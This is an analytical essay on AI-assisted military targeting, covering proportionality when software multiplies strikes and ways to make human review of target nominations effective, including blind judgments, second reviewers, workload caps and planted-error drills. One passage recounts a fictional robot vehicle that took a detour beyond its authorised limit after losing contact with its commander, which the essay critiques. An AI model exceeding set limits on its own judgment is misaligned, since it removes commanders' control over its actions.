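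Suppose an opponent has 1,000 lawful targets, and a strike on any of them would kill 0.2 civilians on average. The 100 most important targets account for half of the military benefit. A staff with time to prepare only those 100 strikes can expect to kill 20 civilians. With software, it can prepare all 1,000 and can expect to kill 200. The last 900 strikes bring the same total benefit as the first 100 but kill nine times as many civilians. Each may still pass the proportionality test, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time.

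Shereshevsky and Shany propose a stricter proportionality test in response. One possible version would require more military benefit for each expected civilian death. If the 1,000 targets have a combined value of 1,000 points, and each of the top 100 is worth five points, each of the others is worth about 0.56. Expected civilian deaths per point are then 0.04 for the top 100 and 0.36 for the rest. A limit of 0.5 would allow every strike, while a limit of 0.1 would allow only strikes on the top 100. Armies don't measure military advantage in points, but the example shows how a stricter limit could restore some of the selectivity that the slower staff had.

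Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical rather than empirical. The faster pace of Israeli strikes in Gaza is consistent with the argument, though looser standards could also explain that pace. In Iran, the supply of aircraft and weapons seems to have limited US forces more than staff time did. Cheaper weapons could ease that limit, which would make the argument matter more.

Supporters of faster targeting can also reply that striking more lawful targets at the start may shorten a war and save civilians later. That is possible, although it did not happen in Iran. If the later strikes shorten the war, their military benefit is larger than in the example, and some would pass even the stricter test.

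A stricter test would be hard to enforce, since the commander who wants to strike also estimates the military advantage and could estimate it higher. Applying the test only to armies that use AI would also be odd, because two identical strikes would face different standards depending on how the staff found the target. To keep the looser rule, an army might avoid software that helps it identify civilians. Applying the stricter test to every army would remove that incentive, but states that already oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons would have little reason to accept a tighter limit on all their attacks.

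## Designing human review that can change the outcome

Even a strict rule protects people only if someone in the headquarters can notice that a target nomination breaks it and stop the strike. Whether an officer can do so depends on working conditions, most of which armed forces can test before a war.

### Conditions a headquarters can test

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and the intention to prevent harm. Someone who reviews nominations therefore needs enough time, evidence independent of the machine's conclusion, the competence to judge that evidence, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

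Time is the easiest condition to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends checking that reviewers have more time than a competent person needs to do the review. Staff can measure that need by giving good analysts old nominations and no deadline. If the analysts need two minutes per nomination and the median review in the headquarters lasts 20 seconds, approval there is a formality.

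To test the evidence, staff can remove the machine's label from a sample of files and see whether reviewers can still tell launchers from lorries. A reviewer who fails may lack good evidence or the skill to judge it. The same paper suggests regular practice without the machine, which maintains that skill and shows how many errors each person catches unaided.

Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. A headquarters can look for these by tracing what happened to refused nominations. If many return a day later under a new number and another officer approves them, the first officer can only delay strikes.

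Penalties are harder to detect because people adjust their behaviour before anyone punishes them. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted fewer AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. The drop was equivalent to overruling about 14 percent of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. A commander who praises high target counts might push reviewers to accept more recommendations. Punishing only wrong approvals would not help, because reviewers would then be safest refusing everything.

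*Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that human oversight can fail if the reviewer has to move too fast, can't see the underlying data or works in an institution that rewards speed over checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A reviewer without those means may be worse than none, because everyone else assumes that someone has checked.

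### How often review is right to change a nomination

Suppose software nominates 500 targets a day and 25 of them are wrong. A reviewer refuses 25 nominations, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are correct. The reviewer has changed the outcome for 5 percent of the nominations, and 60 percent of those changes were right. A colleague who refused 25 at random would also change 5 percent, but would be right about once. A headquarters therefore needs to know both how often reviewers refuse nominations and how often those refusals are right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but a refusal rate that matches the machine's error rate doesn't show that the person is reviewing well.

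*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends checking reviewers' decisions by re-examining past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers caught under their normal load. In the example, 475 nominations pass review, 10 of them wrong. If a second team re-examined 24 approvals a day, it would find about five errors in ten days, but the true share of wrong approvals could still be roughly 1 to 5 percent. The team should also re-examine all 25 refusals, because strike results never show whether a refusal was right.

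### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can record their own judgment before the software displays its label. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, including 76 it got wrong. People who saw the model's top two answers did much better than unaided people on the questions the model got right. On the others they gained almost nothing, because they often adopted its wrong answers. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. An analyst could similarly record how many axles a vehicle has, whether it carries a launch tube and whether anyone lives nearby before seeing the software's label.

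Confidence may explain part of the effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI were less likely to switch to its answer if they felt sure of their own. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale cut the odds of switching by 42 percent, which would lower a 50 percent chance of switching to 37 percent. The analysis covered only 27 people. All of them answered first, so it can't show what answering first achieves. Confidence also makes people keep their own answers when those answers are wrong.

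A reviewer who receives only flagged objects already knows that the software has flagged them. Staff can prevent this by mixing in unflagged objects and asking reviewers what each object is, but this takes time. If a blind judgment adds 30 seconds to each of 500 daily nominations, and reviewers spend a minute on each of 125 unflagged objects, the extra work totals just over six hours a day. Doing this for a random fifth of the nominations, with 25 unflagged objects, would add 75 minutes a day and still show how often reviewers disagree with the software when they can't see its answer.

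### Showing sources and their age

The screen can list the sources behind each nomination, their dates, and whether several of them come from the same picture. Software could then hold back any building without recent evidence of military use. The rule must use the date of that evidence, not the date someone last opened the file. Several analysts had reviewed the school building in Minab without correcting its label, so a rule based on when they opened its file might not have held it back.

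Experiments on other kinds of display give mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Reflection questions made people think more critically, but they still tended to follow wrong advice. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports that showing the intermediate steps behind a recommendation helped in some situations, such as hard tasks with misleading advice.

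Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could reveal a fault. Confirming that a target's coordinates match its file is a generic check. It is more useful to ask what signs would show that the navy had left a naval building, and then look for them in the newest picture.

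If 50 of the 500 nominations rest on old evidence and each takes ten minutes to check against a new image, the checks add a little over eight hours of staff time. The other 450 go ahead without delay.

### A second reviewer

One reviewer who catches 60 percent of the 25 wrong nominations leaves 10. An equally good second reviewer who works independently catches six of these and leaves four. But if the second reviewer sees the first verdict, tends to agree with it and catches only 20 percent of the remaining errors, the second full review stops two errors instead of six, and eight get through.

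The 20 percent is only an illustration, but people do seem to make less effort when they share a task. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier experiments in which two people worked at the same time. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In studies of a chemical-plant task, people checked automated decisions less often when they had a partner, and in one, the two partners together checked about as many as one person alone. Hiding the first verdict prevents copying, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague is also looking can still make less effort.

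Independent reviewers can also make the same mistake if they look at the same picture. Suppose five of the 25 errors are impossible to see in it, and each reviewer catches three-quarters of the other 20. The first reviewer still leaves 10 errors, but the second leaves about six instead of four. Giving the second reviewer a different source, such as radar or a newer image, could expose some of those five.

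Staff also need a rule for disagreements. If either reviewer can block a nomination and each refuses 10 correct ones a day, the headquarters loses nearly 20 good targets daily. It could send disputed nominations to a third reviewer, who would receive about 32 a day, 12 wrong and 20 correct. However, if the third reviewer also catches only 60 percent of errors, about five of the 12 wrong nominations get through, and the daily total of wrong approvals rises from four to nearly nine. That is hardly better than using one reviewer. The third reviewer therefore needs better evidence or more time, and it is much easier to spend ten minutes on each nomination when there are 32 than when there are 500.

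### Caps, and more checks where harm would be greater

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer at each level of risk. When the workload exceeds that limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. If a review takes five minutes and each person spends six hours a day on reviews, the limit is 72 nominations a day. Five reviewers can then handle 360 of the 500, and the commander has to choose which 140 will wait. Staff must also track how long reviews last, because someone who clicks every five seconds could still approve all 72 in six minutes.

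The framework also reserves human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm. Software could turn a camera towards a suspected launcher without approval, because someone can turn it back. A strike on a vehicle in an empty field might need one review, and a strike near homes might need two reviews based on different evidence. If 400 nominations get one two-minute review each and 100 get two ten-minute reviews each, the reviews take about 47 hours of staff time. Giving all 500 two ten-minute reviews would take about 167 hours.

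A wrong label can also put a target at the wrong level of risk. A system that relied on the Minab school's label might have given the school the lightest check. Staff could instead base the level of review on what stands nearby and how many people would die if the label were wrong.

Software can also send people only the cases it is unsure about. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent of the time. If the set has one label, the software proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people chose more accurately with such a set than without one. However, the rate is guaranteed only if new images resemble those that engineers used to set up the method, so fog or camouflage could invalidate the guarantee without any warning on the screen.

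Buyers should measure how much human review a system needs as well as how accurate it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases with one system and 29.6 percent with the other. For 500 nominations, that would be 196 reviews instead of 148.

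### Planting known errors

Airports already test their screeners by adding stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray pictures of real bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require such systems because screeners rarely see a real threat and supervisors need to know who misses too many threats. Some of the added images look unrealistic, which could make the test less effective.

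*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise for AI advice. An organiser plants a mistake in the AI's output, sees whether the user reports it, repairs any harm and explains the exercise afterwards. Users who miss the mistake get a warning, and those who keep missing mistakes take a course. The researchers call someone over-reliant only if they would have done better without the AI. An armed force would therefore need to know how many errors its reviewers catch unaided. If they catch 80 percent alone and 60 percent with the software's label showing, relying on the label probably accounts for the difference. If they catch 60 percent either way, the errors are hard to see.

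Planting ten errors a day gives 100 after ten days. If reviewers catch 60 of them, the team's true catch rate is known to within about 10 percentage points, compared with 30 points after one day. If five reviewers share the planted errors, each sees only 20 in ten days, and the margin for one person is about 21 points, which is too wide to justify ranking or punishing anyone. The estimate also applies only to errors like the planted ones. If real errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 40 percent of them, 15 get through each day instead of 10.

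Testing officers with fake targets is riskier than testing airport screeners with fake guns, because an officer who approves a fake target could send a missile to a real place. Hunter and colleagues therefore say that military drills should be run only in a training environment, with long sessions that imitate a normal watch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* favours planting errors among real approvals, which gives a truer picture of how people perform under load. An armed force could run old cases through a copy of the system that isn't connected to weapons, at unannounced times during a shift, although reviewers might learn to recognise the copy.

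Hunter and colleagues have not yet shown that the drills work. They outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and a drill. They also worry that drills could hurt morale or make people distrust good advice. If drills raised the catch rate from 60 to 70 percent but also raised the number of correct nominations refused each day from 10 to 20, the headquarters would stop two or three more errors a day but lose ten good targets. At five minutes per planted error, ten a day would take 50 minutes of staff time.

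### Logs, strike results and training

A useful log records what reviewers could see, how long they looked, what they decided and what later evidence showed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. A reviewer who rejects one mislabelled lorry may not suspect a wider problem, but someone checking the week's log could find that the software has mislabelled 30 since the fog came in.

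Reviewers also need feedback on their decisions, but strike results supply only part of it. An aerial picture may show a burnt vehicle without showing who was in it, and targets that reviewers refuse produce no strike results at all. Filming a sample of refused targets would provide some of the missing feedback. Collecting this feedback delays no strike because it happens after the decision, but it uses sensors and analysts that a busy headquarters may want elsewhere.

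Training also adds no time to a strike. Kahn and colleagues list it with system design and procedures as a way to reduce automation bias, although the Patriot crews' rote drills seem to have encouraged that bias. Their West Point study did not settle the effect of training. An armed force could measure it by training a random half of its reviewers now and the rest later, and giving both groups the same planted errors. Distinguishing a rise in the share of errors caught, from 60 to 70 percent, from chance would require about 360 planted errors per group, which would take ten weeks at ten a day.

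### Approving, commanding or handling

Reviewing each nomination is only one way to make people responsible for what a machine does. It ensures that someone looks at each target, but the work grows with every nomination. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that if a competent reviewer needs more time than the situation allows, people should set limits on the machine in advance rather than pretend to approve each action.

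*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for armed forces by extending mission command from local units to machines. The commander gives a machine a purpose, limits and a list of events it must report, and the machine chooses how to do the job. A commander might send a drone to search a wood for two hours, forbid it to cross the river, and require a report on any vehicle near the village. Hepworth and colleagues argue that continuous control gives up the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an opponent can jam. They also think it fits poorly with the chain of command, through which armed forces assign responsibility.

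Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the model with a fictional story about a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to ask before any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent, but the robot's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves halfway along. They present this as a success, and with a dying soldier on board it probably is. But the robot also exceeded its limit when it couldn't reach the commander. A machine that selects targets should hold fire when it loses its link. A reconnaissance drone can usually keep looking, because an unnecessary photograph does much less harm than an unnecessary strike.

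Limits also protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. An order to strike only military buildings would not have saved the Minab school. So a commander who relies on limits still needs people to check samples of the machine's selections, and a rule that suspends the machine if they find too many errors.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI systems to combat dogs. A handler doesn't know exactly why a dog behaves as it does, but has worked with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. Wood would pair people with particular AI systems from training onwards and encourage them to trick or break those systems to learn where the systems fail. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use the system, could halt a strike, and would answer for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler would help find faults and have a say in any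 retraining.

The Scarlet Dragon operators who noticed an algorithm's decline had the kind of familiarity Wood wants. But he supports his argument with no experiment, and familiarity can also make people careless. Before trusting handlers' "gut feelings", an armed force could plant errors and test whether handlers catch more of them than other trained reviewers do.

Wood himself lists ways the comparison with dogs fails. One networked fault can affect many machines at once, while a frightened dog causes trouble in one place. People can also become too attached to robots. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. After a software update, a handler who has spent six months learning one version may know much less about its replacement. Pairing may suit a small unit with a few robots, but it would be hard to arrange for the tens of thousands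 of people who use Maven.

The models also differ in who answers for a mistake. A handler can reasonably answer for using a detector in fog when it had never worked well in fog, but not for a database entry that another agency failed to update. A commander can answer for setting limits that were too loose, and a reviewer for ignoring a playground that was clearly visible in the image. A headquarters could combine all three models, provided that each person answers only for what they could know and change.

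### An opponent who skips the checks

The strongest objection to all these measures is that an opponent who skips them will act sooner. If a launcher stays in place for 20 minutes and review takes longer, the launcher drives away and may later fire on a city. Careful review can therefore also lead to deaths, possibly among the civilians that the side conducting it is supposed to protect.

The delay from review depends on when it happens. Suppose that two reviewers need four minutes each, a disputed case takes a third reviewer six minutes, and an aircraft needs 12 minutes to get within range of a launcher. If these steps happen in sequence, the aircraft arrives after 26 minutes and the launcher has gone. If the aircraft leaves at once and the first two reviewers work at the same time, the review takes at most ten minutes and ends while the aircraft is still on its way. The only delay is then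 a final 30-second check. Leaving early uses fuel and may alert the opponent. Reviewers may also find it harder to refuse when an aircraft is already approaching, so staff should compare refusal rates for aircraft on the ground and in the air.

| Stage | Checks that fit there | Delay to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Before a crisis | Updating old records, training, planted errors, setting limits and risk levels | None |
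| While sensors track the target and aircraft approach | Blind first and second reviews, comparison with a newer picture, settling disagreements | None if they finish in time |
| Just before the weapon is released | Confirming that the target is still there and that no civilians have arrived | Seconds or minutes |
| After the strike | Logs, re-examination of past decisions, retraining | None |

Much of the work belongs in the first row, but armed forces have to plan for it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imaginary targeting system through the Pentagon's process for buying software and finds no fixed step for verifying, before the program enters its execution phase, that meaningful human oversight will be technically possible. A headquarters that discovers during a war that its screens can't hide the machine's answer or show the age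 of a source will have to do without those checks or wait for new software.

Review also has fewer drawbacks when something else limits the pace of strikes. If a headquarters receives 500 nominations a day and can strike only 300 targets, 200 nominations have to wait anyway. Reviewers can work during that wait, and if they are overcautious and reject 20 correct nominations, the number of strikes need not fall. In this example, an opponent who strikes all the wrong nominations wastes 25 weapons a day, while a side with two independent reviewers wastes at most four.

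The objection remains strong when a target is about to act. If a launcher is already raising its missile, nobody has time to compare a second source, and preparation cannot reveal whether a bus has just pulled up beside the launcher. The commander must decide beforehand what evidence will be enough, how many civilian deaths to risk and who may fire, and must accept more mistakes. An opponent who learns of this exception can exploit it by placing decoys with raised tubes near homes.
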